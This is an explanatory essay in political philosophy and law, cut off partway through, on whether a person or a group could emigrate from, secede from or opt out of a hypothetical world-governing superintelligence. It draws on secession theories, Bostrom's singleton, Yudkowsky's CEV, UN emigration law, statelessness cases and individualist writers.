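# Individual exit versus group secession from a superintelligence's jurisdiction

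## How emigration, secession and opting out differ

A person who no longer wants to live under a political authority can emigrate, try to take the land she lives on out of the state (secession), or stay where she is and ask that the rules stop applying to her (opting out). Philosophers and lawyers have written extensively about secession by provinces and peoples, and human rights law has long protected individuals who want to emigrate. Nearly all of this work assumes a world of many states. Some writers on artificial intelligence think that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could one day enforce rules over the whole world. No such authority exists, and if one did, it is unclear whether anyone could leave it, and whether a right to leave would belong to each person or only to groups.

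Leaving an authority means leaving its jurisdiction, the people and territory over which it claims the right to make and enforce rules. Emigration, secession and opting out differ in their effect on that territory's border.

### Crossing a boundary and moving it

The philosopher Allen Buchanan, in his book *Secession* (1991), which John Tomasi reviews in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, distinguishes opponents of a state by how much of its authority they deny. A revolutionary denies all of it and wants to overthrow the government or force basic changes to the constitution, the economy or the social order. An emigrant accepts that the state may go on ruling everyone who stays, and disputes only its power to stop her from leaving. Leaving takes her out of the state's jurisdiction but does not change its borders.

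A secessionist also leaves the state in existence, with its authority over everyone else intact. She denies its authority over herself, the other members of her group and the land they occupy. She gets out of its jurisdiction by having the boundary redrawn so that she is outside it. The rest of the original state is then called the remainder state.

Secession always involves a claim to territory, and emigration never does. Secessionists must justify both leaving and taking the land, since the remaining state claims it too. Sometimes one argument does both. When a state has annexed a region unjustly, as the Soviet Union did the Baltic republics, Buchanan treats secession as an owner taking back stolen property. He also allows that a group facing extermination by its own state may acquire a new claim to land simply because it needs somewhere to defend itself.

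Under present law, whether a group may leave without the state's consent depends on whether it keeps any territory. Sam (2021), in *The Right of Exit*, a dissertation on emigration and secession, imagines a band of Texans, led by oil tycoons, who renounce their American citizenship because they dislike a new president's taxes and regulations. They are seceding if they try to keep any part of Texas, and international law forbids that unless the United States agrees. Otherwise they are emigrating, and the United States must let them go. Sam takes the right to emigrate to include both physically leaving the country and giving up its citizenship. Sam thinks the law is wrong to let everything depend on territory, because either way the country loses the Texans' taxes and whatever it spent on educating them. Sam proposes putting some conditions on emigration, but someone who accepts this objection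 could equally conclude that secession should be easier.

A person opts out when she asks for release from some or all of an authority's rules without moving away or trying to change its borders. Release from one rule does not take her out of the jurisdiction. A conscientious objector whom the state excuses from military service is still a citizen, and the state can usually withdraw the exemption. Release from every rule is harder to classify. If none of the state's rules apply to her in her own house, the state has no jurisdiction over it. This is individual secession, in which one person does with a plot of land what a secessionist movement tries to do with a province.

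Buchanan called individual secession "intriguing" but set it aside. He called people who claim such a right "individual independents" and reserved "secessionists" for groups. He defined the right to secede as a group's right to act collectively for independence from the existing state, which includes taking territory. He had an argument for making it a group's right, but the terminology alone doesn't justify that restriction, and a lone person claiming her own land fits the rest of his description quite well.

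Most seceding regions lie on the edge of the state they leave, but some lie wholly inside it, which Buchanan compares to the hole in a donut. A single household would almost always be in this position. He also describes local secession, in which part of a county breaks away to form a new county but both remain under the same national government.

### What a right to leave amounts to

A "right to secede" can mean either a permission or a claim-right, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, philosophers often fail to say which they mean. A permission means only that the group does nothing wrong by leaving. A claim-right also places a duty on everyone else, including the state, not to obstruct the exit. Without a claim-right, a group might be free to secede while the state was equally free to prevent it. Even a claim-right to secede is usually understood as one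 that sufficiently weighty considerations, such as the risk of war, can override.

Exit can also be negotiated or unilateral. Norway left Sweden in 1905 by agreement. Canada's federal government asked the Supreme Court of Canada (1998) whether Quebec could secede unilaterally, which the court took to mean without principled negotiation with the rest of the federation. The court answered that Quebec could not. A clear majority for secession on a clear question would have no legal effect by itself, but it would oblige the other governments to negotiate, and the negotiators would have to deal with the rights of minorities inside and outside Quebec. This is more than a permission to leave but less than a full claim-right, because the other governments must negotiate but what they must concede is not fixed in advance.

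The court was stricter on international law. It found a right to secede for peoples under colonial rule or foreign subjugation, and possibly for a people whose own state denies it any meaningful self-government. It expected all other peoples to pursue self-determination within their existing states.

Theories of secession mostly concern the hardest case, a unilateral claim-right, and they fall into three families.

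Under a remedial theory, a group has a right to secede only as a last resort against serious injustice, such as mass killing, unjust annexation or a state's persistent violation of an autonomy agreement. Defenders of this view compare secession to revolution, and hold that a sufficiently just state may keep its territory even if many people in one region would rather secede.

Under a plebiscitary theory, a majority in part of a state may take that part out even if they have suffered no injustice and don't share a language, a religion or anything else except the wish to leave. Christopher Wellman, the most prominent defender of this view, adds that both resulting states must be able to function.

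Ascriptivist theories give the right to secede to groups whose members did not choose to belong, especially nations. Critics object that almost every state contains several nations, often living on the same land, so giving each nation its own state would invite endless conflict over borders.

None of these theories of secession was designed for a single person, but some could apply to one. A theory that allows secession as a remedy for persecution could apply, since a state can persecute one person. A theory that requires a majority in the seceding territory could also apply, since one person is trivially a majority on her own plot. A theory that reserves secession for nations excludes her, because one person is not a nation.

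The encyclopedia entry also argues that no one family of theories is right everywhere. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia set off an ethnic war, while Norway's departure from Sweden was peaceful. Where secession is likely to bring mass violence, outsiders may have good reason to stop it. If they have no duty not to interfere, the group has no claim-right to secede. The remedial theory looks better where the risk of violence is high, and the plebiscitary theory where it is low. If that is correct, the right to leave a superintelligence's jurisdiction depends partly on how dangerous leaving would be.

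### One authority over the whole world

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Such a machine would have jurisdiction over everyone and every place within its reach, and it would also decide where the internal borders ran.

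A superintelligence that no one can leave need not be oppressive, or even noticeable. Bostrom suggests that it might enforce only certain background conditions, for instance to guarantee security, and otherwise leave its inhabitants to pursue their separate aims, as people do in a liberal democracy. How heavily an authority rules and how far its jurisdiction extends are separate matters. A person could live under a very light singleton for decades without complaint, and still have no way to leave if she later wanted to.

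The machine's actions would depend on the goal its builders gave it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), sets out a well-known proposal for that goal, called CEV. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't get him the diamond, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition, as distinct from his decision, is for box B. CEV applies this distinction to all of humankind and to much larger questions. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree.

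Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer account of CEV, says that an AI should protect people from being killed, because nearly everyone would want that on reflection. People would probably go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave them alone on that question. The article also warns that CEV is far too difficult to be the goal of the first advanced AI.

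Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might override a mild and confused preference of 60%. This gives a determined minority more influence than a referendum would, but each person's wishes are still only an input to one decision for everybody.

Yudkowsky's CEV proposal includes an exit, which he calls an escape hatch. If humankind's extrapolated wishes were against being governed in this way, the AI would replace itself with something else or shut down. This exit depends on the wishes of humanity as a whole, so a single person whose wishes ran against the rest could not use it. Yudkowsky considered starting from each individual's volition instead but decided against it. He argued that humanity could move from a collective arrangement to an individual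 one but could not move back, so a mistake in the rules for how individuals interact would be permanent. He accepted that an individual arrangement might make sense as the final one. A right of personal exit could therefore exist under CEV if humankind's extrapolated wishes favoured it.

### One person, one village, one province

If a superintelligence ruled every country, people could not leave its jurisdiction by emigrating. Bostrom counts emigration among the things that limit the damage a bad state can do today, and notes that it would not work against a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* makes the same objection to a world state run by humans, because people would have nowhere else to go if it turned oppressive. The essay concedes that a world state might remove barriers to migration, so that people could move between regions more freely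 than they do now. That could be worth a lot to someone who wanted to leave if the regions had different laws, but the rules common to all regions would still apply wherever they went.

A person can emigrate from a superintelligence's jurisdiction only if some place lies outside it. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes one such place, a galaxy free of advanced AI that any living person could choose. Someone has to set the boundary of that place before anyone can move there. In a world of states, an emigrant moves to a country that already exists, and her leaving changes no borders. Under a single world authority, even emigration depends on a prior decision about territory, which used to distinguish secession from emigration.

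If a person has nowhere to emigrate to, she can ask to opt out, and the AI may excuse her from some of its rules while she remains within its jurisdiction. Or she can try to secede with her house and garden, which would become a small enclave surrounded by the AI's jurisdiction.

The residents of a village could also break away from their province and either govern themselves or join the province next door. In Buchanan's terms, this is local secession. It changes provincial boundaries but leaves the AI's jurisdiction the same size. To leave that jurisdiction, the villagers would have to remove the whole village from it, including the homes of any neighbours who wanted to stay.

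When a whole province votes on secession, many people can end up on the losing side. In October 2026, Alberta voted on whether to begin a process that could have led to a later referendum on leaving Canada. ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) reported early, unofficial results of 76% for remaining and close to 24% for starting the process, with more than 1.5 million votes counted. Dissenters are people in the voting area whose preference about leaving lost. An Albertan separatist may still emigrate if another country will accept her, but she could not emigrate under a world authority. If a province left the AI's jurisdiction, there would be two jurisdictions again. A dissenter who preferred the AI's rule could then move back into it, but she would lose her home and whatever else she could not carry.

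A singleton that let a province go might no longer be a singleton. By Bostrom's definition, a world government on Earth does not qualify if independent space colonies exist within its reach, and a truly independent province would seem to raise the same difficulty. If the AI merely left a province alone and could take it back at any time, the province would have permission to be absent but not a claim-right, which would require the AI to have a duty not to interfere. Courts, foreign governments and the prospect of resistance sometimes hold a state to such a duty. Nothing outside a singleton could hold it to one, so its builders would have to make respect for the duty part of its goal.

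A superintelligence would also change the dangers of leaving. If nobody could threaten it, it could presumably stop a war between a breakaway province and its neighbours, which weakens the usual reason for allowing secession only in extreme cases. But Bostrom argues that a good singleton could prevent arms races with catastrophic weapons, and a province outside its control might start one. A lone householder is less likely to do so than a province, though with powerful enough technology the risk might not be negligible.

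Three questions remain open. Can one person secede, or does an individual have at most a right to move away? Which unit should hold the right to leave: the person, the voluntary association, the territorial majority or the people? And if a group votes to leave, what happens to the members who voted against it?

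## What the right to emigrate gives a single person

International law lets a single person leave a country without winning a vote or showing that her government has wronged her. Article 13(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in December 1948, gives everyone the right to leave "any country, including his own", and to return to his own. The Soviet Union, which did not let its people travel freely abroad, fiercely opposed the article but abstained in the vote on it, according to Utrecht University's *Article 13*.

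Unlike the Declaration, the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) is a treaty. Its Article 12(2) repeats the right to leave in nearly the same words. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors how states apply the Covenant and explains its interpretation of Article 12 in *General Comment No. 27* (1999).

### What a state must allow and what it may restrict

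On the committee's reading, a person needs no particular reason to leave, and the right covers short trips as well as permanent emigration. It is a claim-right, because the state has a duty not to obstruct her. The state also has some duty to help. International travel usually requires a passport, so her government must issue her one, even if she already lives abroad. It can't justify a refusal by saying she could return home without one.

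Governments have found many other ways to keep people in. The committee lists passport fees far above the cost of issuing one, compulsory deposits to cover the traveller's return, and demands for supporting statements from employers or relatives. Some governments have had applicants fired or their children expelled from school.

A state may restrict the right to emigrate only to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The restriction must be set out in a law with precise criteria, and it must be necessary, proportionate and the least intrusive measure that would work. The committee says a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because she knows state secrets. A rule that a woman needs a man's consent to travel also violates the right.

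Economic loss is not on the list of permitted grounds for restricting emigration. A government that wanted to stop its doctors from leaving would presumably have to cite public health or patients' rights, and then show that nothing milder, such as better pay, would keep enough of them.

### No duty to admit, and no release for those who stay

These duties fall mainly on the state that a person is leaving. She has a general right to enter only her own country. The UN Human Rights Committee counts the choice of destination as part of the right to leave, but says that a foreigner facing expulsion can choose a state only if that state agrees. Article 14 of the Declaration adds a right to seek and enjoy asylum from persecution, but it doesn't oblige any particular state to grant asylum.

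Some philosophers think this makes the law incoherent, since nobody can leave one country without entering another. Oberman (2016), in *Immigration as a Human Right*, argues for a human right to immigrate, based on people's essential interests in being free to make important personal decisions. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, also derives a right to immigrate, though a more specific one, from the case for emigration. States have accepted neither argument. In practice, whether someone can use her right to leave often depends on whether another government wants to admit her.

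The right also doesn't exempt people from a state's laws while they stay there. Sharp defines it as a moral claim-right to physically leave a state's territory, and distinguishes it from a right to renounce citizenship or shed political obligations. An emigrant normally remains a citizen and may still have obligations to her country. Anyone who stays is subject to its laws, whether or not she is a citizen.

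Erez (2025), in *Citizenship Renunciation without Emigration*, goes further and proposes letting people renounce their citizenship while still living in the country. Long-term foreign residents can choose not to become citizens, so Erez asks why citizens can't give up the status without leaving. Renunciation would be a political act that cuts a person's tie to the state but leaves her place in society intact. She would be in roughly the position of a foreign resident. Renouncing might matter a great deal to someone who doesn't want to share responsibility for what her government does. But she would still be under its jurisdiction, because foreign residents have to pay taxes and obey the criminal law.

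Many states refuse even ordinary renunciation of citizenship. *Permanent Membership* (Harbers and Steele, 2023) counts 17 democracies and 21 autocracies that prohibit it. The democracies are more likely to use an explicit rule, while autocracies also use administrative obstacles or fail to process requests.

### People who renounced one citizenship and took no other

*Emigration, Secession, & Taxation* (2023) treats leaving a country and renouncing its nationality as settled human rights, and bases the right to renounce on Article 15(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 15(2) forbids states to deny anyone the right to *change* nationality, and Article 15(1) gives everyone the right to a nationality. Neither clearly covers a person who wants to become stateless, which a few people have tried to do.

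Garry Davis, an American actor who had flown bombers in the Second World War, renounced his nationality at the United States embassy in Paris on 25 May 1948. He believed that sovereign states were leading the world into a final war, and he wanted to be a citizen of the world instead. He later declared a world government and travelled on passports it issued. *Matter of Davis* (1978), a Board of Immigration Appeals decision, records that he got into trouble with the authorities in Paris for lacking proper papers, that Britain deported him to the United States when his work permit ran out, and that he returned to the United States several times on immigrant visas, giving his nationality as "stateless".

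In May 1977 Davis landed at Dulles Airport, outside Washington, with only a passport issued by his own organisation. He told the immigration officer that Article 13(2) entitled him to return to his country. An immigration judge ordered him excluded, and the board dismissed his appeal. It held that his renunciation had taken full effect even though it left him stateless, so he was a foreigner without a visa. He could have asked a relative to sponsor him for a visa. At his hearing the government's lawyer had suggested that he apply for citizenship as a war veteran, but Davis declined.

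The UN Human Rights Committee has since taken a broader view of what counts as a person's "own country". A country qualifies, at least, if a person's special ties to it make him more than a mere foreigner there. Davis grew up American, and his mother, brother, sisters and eldest daughter were citizens, so he might have had a case on this reading. But the committee's examples are people whose nationality a state took away or refused to recognise, and Davis had given his up voluntarily.

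Thomas Jolley objected to one law, the draft, and left for Canada in early 1967 to avoid it. He asked for conscientious objector status and did not get it. In May he renounced his citizenship before the American consul in Toronto. The next day he wrote to his draft board that this had ended all his obligations to the United States. By the following March he was back in the United States without a visa, and the government moved to deport him.

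In *Jolley v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1971), Thomas Glenn Jolley argued before the Fifth Circuit that the draft had forced him to renounce his U.S. citizenship. The majority rejected his argument, reasoning that he disliked the draft law but was not coerced, since he could have obeyed it. It also held that he was inadmissible because he had stayed abroad to avoid military service, an obligation he thought he had ended by renouncing. Judge Rives dissented. He doubted that Jolley had intended to become stateless, and he considered deportation a much harsher penalty than prosecution for draft evasion.

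A dissenting member of the Board of Immigration Appeals in *Matter of Jolley* (1970) called Jolley's deportation improbable, and he was right. Canada did not want Jolley back. In 1974 Jolley was still in the United States as a deportable foreigner, and he died in 2014 in North Carolina, where he was born. Joel Slater had a similar experience after renouncing his American citizenship in Australia in 1987 to protest American foreign policy. Australia deported him to the United States, and he spent six years looking for a country that would take him before he got his citizenship back.

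One person can legally give up her membership in a state by her own decision, as Davis and Jolley both did. They lost their right to live in the United States, but its laws still applied to them in full whenever they were there. A stateless person is subject to some state's laws almost anywhere she can live, because almost all habitable land belongs to a state.

The 82 parties to UNHCR's *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness* (1961), as listed in the United Nations treaty register, have agreed to limit renunciation of nationality. Under Article 7, if a state permits renunciation, it takes effect only if the person has or acquires another nationality. This rule does not apply where it would conflict with the rights to leave a country and to seek asylum in Articles 13 and 14 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The exception presumably protects someone whose state uses her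 nationality as a reason to stop her from leaving.

The Board of Immigration Appeals thought the Convention would not have helped Davis even if the United States had joined it, citing an exception for people who give definite evidence of repudiating their allegiance. But that exception comes from Article 8, which deals with states taking nationality away, and a state can use it only if it reserved the power when it joined. The exception gives individuals no right to become stateless. UNHCR's *Guidelines on Statelessness No. 5* (2020) likewise list voluntary renunciation among the grounds for losing a nationality when the loss does not leave the person stateless.

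The Convention has a humane purpose, since stateless people often have no government to protect them. But it also means that a person can't give up one state's nationality unless another state accepts her as a national.

### Grotius on one leaver and many

None of these texts limits how many people may leave at once. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius did, in *De Jure Belli ac Pacis* (*On the Law of War and Peace*, 1625). In book II, chapter 5, section 24, he argued that subjects may not leave a state in large groups, because civil society could not survive if they were free to do so. He thought the departure of individuals was different, just as drawing water from a river is different from diverting it.

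Grotius held that even an individual had to consider the people she left behind. If the state was heavily in debt, she was expected to pay her share before leaving. If it had gone to war relying on the number of its citizens, she was expected to provide an equally capable substitute.

Grotius's argument doesn't quite show that individuals have a right to leave that groups lack. The number of people who leave is what threatens the state, and it makes little difference whether they go together. More than two and a half million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, mostly alone or with their families, and the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. If a state may forbid departures that would ruin it, East Germany had at least an argument for closing the border against each of those people. But a religious community of fifty could leave a large country together with little effect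 on anyone else. Grotius's argument therefore supports a limit on harmful departures, whether people leave alone or in a group.

Modern law has rejected the argument for emigration. Each person has the right to leave, even if a million others do so in the same year. Most theories of secession reverse Grotius's preference, giving the right to large groups and withholding it from individuals, mainly for reasons to do with territory and the ability to govern it. But if the only concern is damage to the remaining state, a household seceding with its garden would do much less than a province.

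### Whether a state may attach conditions to leaving

Grotius's point about debts is still disputed, now mostly over the brain drain, the emigration of doctors, nurses and other skilled people from poor countries. Each departure is an individual choice, but together they can leave a health service short of staff. The philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake debate this in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015). Brock holds that a poor country with a legitimate government may, under certain conditions, require skilled citizens to work at home for a limited period or to pay tax after they leave.

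Blake thinks that restricting emigration treats talented citizens of poor countries unfairly, and he considers the right to leave as important as freedom of conscience. In *In defence of departure*, Blake (2017) replies to four critics whose positions resemble Brock's, and maintains that the right holds even when suspending it would strengthen the country's institutions. Oberman (2016), in *Emigration in a Time of Cholera*, also opposes restrictions, but on the narrower ground that too little is known about the effects of the brain drain to make a compelling case for them. Better data could in principle overturn Oberman's conclusion but not Blake's, because Blake denies that benefits to institutions can justify preventing a person from leaving.

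In a chapter of a 2016 collection edited by Fine and Ypi, the political theorist Anna Stilz argues that the right to leave a state is not unqualified. According to Sharp, she bases the right on people's interest in developing their moral powers, John Rawls's term for the capacities to act justly and to pursue one's own idea of a good life. Sharp also cites her for the point that leaving a state doesn't necessarily end a person's obligations to it. If some obligations survive, the state may have a claim to enforce them.

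How far the right to emigrate goes depends on what justifies it, and Sharp finds that none of the usual justifications fully supports it. One is that people need to be able to escape a state that fails to protect their basic rights. This gives refugees a very strong claim but gives Norwegians, whose rights are safe, no claim. Another is the general value of free movement, which gives Norwegians a claim too, but one that other interests can often outweigh. A third is that staying in a country counts as consent to its rule only if one is free to leave. Sharp rejects this argument because leaving is too burdensome for staying to be a real choice.

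Christopher Wellman, whose plebiscitary theory of secession the previous section described, argues from freedom of association that a state may not force a citizen to stay in a political relationship with it, just as a husband may not force his wife to stay in a marriage. The analogy is a good argument against banning emigration but a weaker one against charging people to emigrate, because people who leave a marriage often have to pay maintenance.

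Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a state may require of people who leave. Blake's objection seems strongest against compulsory service, which keeps a person in the country, even if only for a year or two, whereas a tax lets her leave. Sam would allow legitimate states that respect human rights to tax emigrants on their worldwide income, every year if necessary, to recover great losses that the states have unjustly suffered through unrestricted emigration. But an emigrant who pays tax to her old country every year is still partly under its authority, and the longer the tax lasts, the less her departure resembles an exit from its jurisdiction.

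### If there were only one authority

Two of Sharp's thought experiments come close to the case of a superintelligence that governs the whole world. In the first, Canada justly annexes the United States and then forbids anyone to leave. Canadians can now move around a much larger area than before, so if free movement were all that mattered, this ban would be less bad than one imposed before the annexation. Sharp thinks the ban is in one respect no less objectionable. In the second, the world consists of one enormous country, Macroland, and a few tiny ones. Macrolanders who can't emigrate miss very little, yet something still seems especially wrong with confining them.

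Suppose that the tiny countries disappear as well. Macroland no longer needs a ban, because there is nowhere to go. Its people have lost whatever Sharp thinks was valuable about being able to leave, but their government isn't violating the right to emigrate, because it isn't obstructing anyone. A superintelligence could likewise comply with Article 13(2) while nobody ever left its jurisdiction. To get out, a person would need a different right, one that obliged the AI to leave some habitable place outside its rule or to let her remove her own land from its jurisdiction.

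If people had somewhere to go outside the superintelligence's jurisdiction, the existing right to emigrate would become useful again. The AI could not demand a reason for leaving or charge an exorbitant exit fee. The arguments for holding people back would also be weaker than for states. A superintelligence that could run hospitals and defend itself without human help would not need to keep its doctors or soldiers. Its order would also survive mass departures, which Grotius feared would make a state collapse. It might still restrict departures on security grounds. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's standard, it would have to show that nothing less intrusive would work, although there might be no independent body to check.

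Some related protections would matter even if no place were outside the AI's jurisdiction. Article 13(1), on movement and residence within a state, would protect people who moved between the AI's regions. The committee reads the right to enter one's own country as a right to remain there, and as a ban on mass expulsion and forced population transfers. By analogy, an AI that set aside a territory for people who rejected its rule could not force them to move there.

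Renunciation would offer even less. The law that Davis and Jolley used requires an American to renounce before a consular or diplomatic officer in a foreign state, except in wartime. A world authority with the same requirement would have no foreign states in which to post an officer, so Davis, who hoped for a world government, could not have renounced under one as he did in Paris. If the authority also kept the rule in the 1961 Convention, nobody could ever give up membership, because there would be no second nationality to acquire.

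## The argument that a lone individual may secede

The right to emigrate does not help someone who wants to be free of her state but stay in her home. Since the mid-nineteenth century, a few individualist writers have argued that she may stop being a member of the state without leaving. In their view, she needs no vote, grievance or permission, and the state has a duty to leave her and her property alone.

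### Spencer's voluntary outlaw

In *The Right to Ignore the State*, a chapter of his 1851 book *Social Statics*, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer derived an individual's right to secede from his law of equal freedom, which holds that everyone may do as she likes so long as she doesn't infringe the same freedom in others. He argued that a person who stops paying taxes and gives up the state's protection infringes nobody's freedom, because she only withholds something, while a state that takes her money anyway infringes hers. Spencer concluded that she is free to choose "voluntary outlawry".

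Spencer pictured government as an agent that several people employ together. If A and B decide to hire an agent and C declines, they can't make C a party to the agreement. Spencer thought this held for any number of people.

Spencer also attacked the idea that a majority vote settles the matter. Almost everyone agrees that a majority may not drown children or enslave a minority. Spencer thought this was because such acts violate equal freedom, and inferred that a majority may not commit small violations either, such as taxing someone who wants nothing from the state. This inference is too quick, since someone could hold that killing and slavery are wrong because of how much they take from people, and still allow majorities to impose a modest tax.

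Spencer's comparison with religion is more persuasive. English law had once prescribed what people believed and how they worshipped, and had made them pay for the established church. Dissenters refused, and by 1851 the English accepted, at least in theory, that the state should stay out of religion. Spencer asked why a person could rightly refuse to pay for teaching she thought harmful but not for a policy she thought harmful. One possible answer is that neighbours can belong to different churches without getting in each other's way, but can't so easily live under different police forces.

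Spencer did not expect anyone to use the right soon. He wrote that recognising it would produce anarchy in a thoroughly vicious community, a danger that Christopher Wellman later used to argue against unlimited exit. It would do no harm in a completely virtuous community, but people there would hardly need a government. This is a large concession, because it means the right could be sound in principle but ruinous in every society that has existed so far. Spencer left the chapter out when he reissued the book in 1892.

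### Spooner on the Constitution, voting and taxes

In his pamphlet series *No Treason* (1867–1870), Lysander Spooner asked whether the defeated Southerners had been traitors. He was an American abolitionist, but he thought the North had fought to force a government on people who didn't want it. He argued that treason means betrayal, and that nobody can betray a government he never pledged himself to.

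Spooner's argument gave the Southern states no more authority than the Union. He held that a man owed neither his state nor the nation anything he hadn't agreed to, whereas Southerners had held that he owed allegiance first to his state, and Northerners that he owed it first to the nation. So by his reasoning, Virginia's decision to secede could not bind a Virginian who wanted to stay in the Union, let alone the people whom Virginians had enslaved.

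He found the same principle in the American Revolution. If Britain needed the consent of three million colonists to rule them, it also needed the consent of three people, or of one man living "on a separate farm, or in a separate house". The man could withdraw for good or bad reasons, just as he could leave a church. The history doesn't quite support this last claim, because the Declaration of Independence gives a long list of injuries to justify the break. A defender of the remedial theory could cite the Revolution with at least as much justification.

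Spooner then disputed the usual evidence that Americans had agreed to their government. Even if the Constitution was a contract, he argued, the people who made it were dead and could not bind their descendants, just as a man who builds a house for himself and his posterity cannot oblige his grandchildren to live in it. He added that nobody had signed the Constitution, and that a court established under it would not accept an unsigned paper as proof of a five-dollar debt.

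Spooner also argued that voting did not show consent. He estimated that only about a sixth of the population could vote in his day, and that about a ninth usually did. A vote for an officer with a one-year term could bind the voter for a year at most. Many people voted for candidates who lost or never had a chance, and he counted them as opponents of the government. Because the ballot was secret, nobody could prove who had supported it. Those who did vote were often acting in self-defence, like a conscript who shoots to save his own life, because the state would tax and command them whatever they did and the ballot was the only defence it allowed them.

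The argument about numbers is weaker now that more people can vote. Secrecy shows only that nobody can identify the voters who consent, not that there are none. The argument about self-defence would hold under any reform of the ballot, because it depends only on the fact that the state also rules people who don't vote.

Paying tax is even weaker evidence of consent, since the state punishes those who refuse. Spooner compared the government to a highwayman and thought the highwayman more honest, because he doesn't claim to be protecting his victims and goes away once he has robbed them. The taxpayer also can't identify the people she has supposedly made a contract with, since she meets only their collector.

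Spooner proposed that people who liked the Constitution should sign it, apply its laws to one another and leave everybody else in peace. The state would then be a voluntary association, with non-members living among its members.

### From the village to the person

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises approached individual secession through the problem of border disputes. In *Liberalism* (1927), he argued that the inhabitants of any village or district should be able to leave their state by plebiscite, either to form a new one or to join another. He thought this was the only reliable way to prevent revolutions and wars. In his view, the right belonged to the inhabitants of a territory, whatever their language, and a nation could not use it to claim people who didn't want to join.

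Mises wrote that if there were any way to give every individual the right to secede, "it would have to be done". He thought only "technical considerations" prevented this. A region needed a single administration, so he gave the right to the majority in any area large enough to be an administrative unit.

The American economist Murray Rothbard extended the right to secede to individuals. *Breaking Away*, a book from the Mises Institute, quotes him as saying that Canada and the United States can be separate countries without anyone complaining of anarchy. He asks why New York City may not then secede from its state, a neighbourhood from the city, and finally each house and each person. He thought the state would by then have practically disappeared, and people would buy their defence on the market.

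Mises allowed villages to secede but not individuals, because in 1927 a separate legal order for every house would have overwhelmed any government. A superintelligence might easily keep track of millions of them, and Mises's main reason for refusing individuals would then no longer apply. It would still have to deal with smoke, noise and disease, which cross property lines however good its records are.

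The philosopher Harry Beran made consent the basis of a modern theory of secession. Webb (2006) reports in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* that Beran holds each individual to have moral dominion over herself, so only her own consent can make her a member of any association, including a state. On this view, a state has no enforceable moral claim on her beyond what she has freely accepted. Beran uses this premise to defend secession by groups that vote for it, but the premise does not require a group.

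In *Secession as a Human Right*, the economist Nicolaus Tideman (2004) argues that any individual or group may secede from any sovereign body. He reasons that if people have rights to themselves, they must be free to form sovereign bodies with others who agree to it. He combines this with the view that territory and other gifts of nature belong equally to everyone, and argues that a world with a right to secede is feasible.

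### The shared argument and its objections

These writers differ in their starting points, but their case for individual secession comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each person owns herself, or at least has the final say over her own life.
2. An authority may rule a person only if she has actually consented to it.
3. She can refuse her consent, and she can withdraw it after giving it.
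4. Therefore she may leave a state's authority without moving away.

Self-ownership doesn't settle who owns the land. Nobody made the ground under a lone seceder's house, and a state could admit that it has no claim on her body or her labour and still claim some authority over its territory. Spooner could reply that the state got its claim by force, so hers is better if it rests on purchase or work. On Tideman's view of natural resources, land belongs equally to everyone, so the state has no special claim to it, but her claim is limited too.

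The argument depends mostly on the demand for actual consent. Some defenders of the state say that people consent tacitly by living under an elected government. Spencer replied that this theory treats a citizen as consenting whether she votes for the winner, votes for the loser (because taking part means accepting the result) or stays at home (because she then made no protest). Nothing she does can count as consent if she has no way to refuse.

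Webb objects that some duties don't depend on consent. A parent can't cancel her duties to her child by announcing that she no longer agrees to them, and a doctor can't cancel her duties to a patient that way either. These duties exist because the child and the patient are vulnerable. Vulnerable people also depend on courts and police, so perhaps a citizen has a duty to support those institutions even if she never agreed to.

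An individualist can accept the examples and dispute the comparison with citizenship. A doctor chose her profession, and most parents chose to have children. Their cases show that people can't always drop a responsibility they took on, but not that responsibilities arise without choice. The parent of an unplanned child is a harder case. But she owes her care to one particular child, who would suffer without it, and she can often meet the duty by finding someone else to take over. One taxpayer's departure from a large state may leave nobody noticeably worse off. Webb himself claims only that consent may not govern every relationship, including a person's relationship to the state. A defender of the state still has to show that citizenship is relevantly like parenthood. The examples do suggest that a person may owe something when she leaves, such as the substitute Grotius expected from an emigrant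 in wartime.

If a mother withdraws her home from the state's jurisdiction, she takes her young children with her, although they have not agreed to it. Spooner denied that the founders could bind their posterity, and by the same reasoning she can't bind her children. The state could argue that it still has a duty to protect them, and so a reason to enter the home.

Withdrawing consent is hardest to defend for people who actually gave it. A naturalised citizen takes an oath, and most people think promises are binding. Spooner answered that the Constitution sets no period for which its supporters are bound, so even the original ones had joined an association they could leave at will. He made an exception for people who enter the government's service and pledge fidelity, because he thought they would be traitors if they then betrayed it. Rothbard went further, arguing that nobody may force a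 person to keep such a promise, though she might owe damages for breaking it.

### Land, roads and protection

Even if all three premises are true, she has to justify keeping her land, because a state could accept them and still ask her to leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, whom Webb quotes, thinks wanting to leave is in principle enough to make a secession acceptable, but says the parties must still settle which land and other property the leavers may take.

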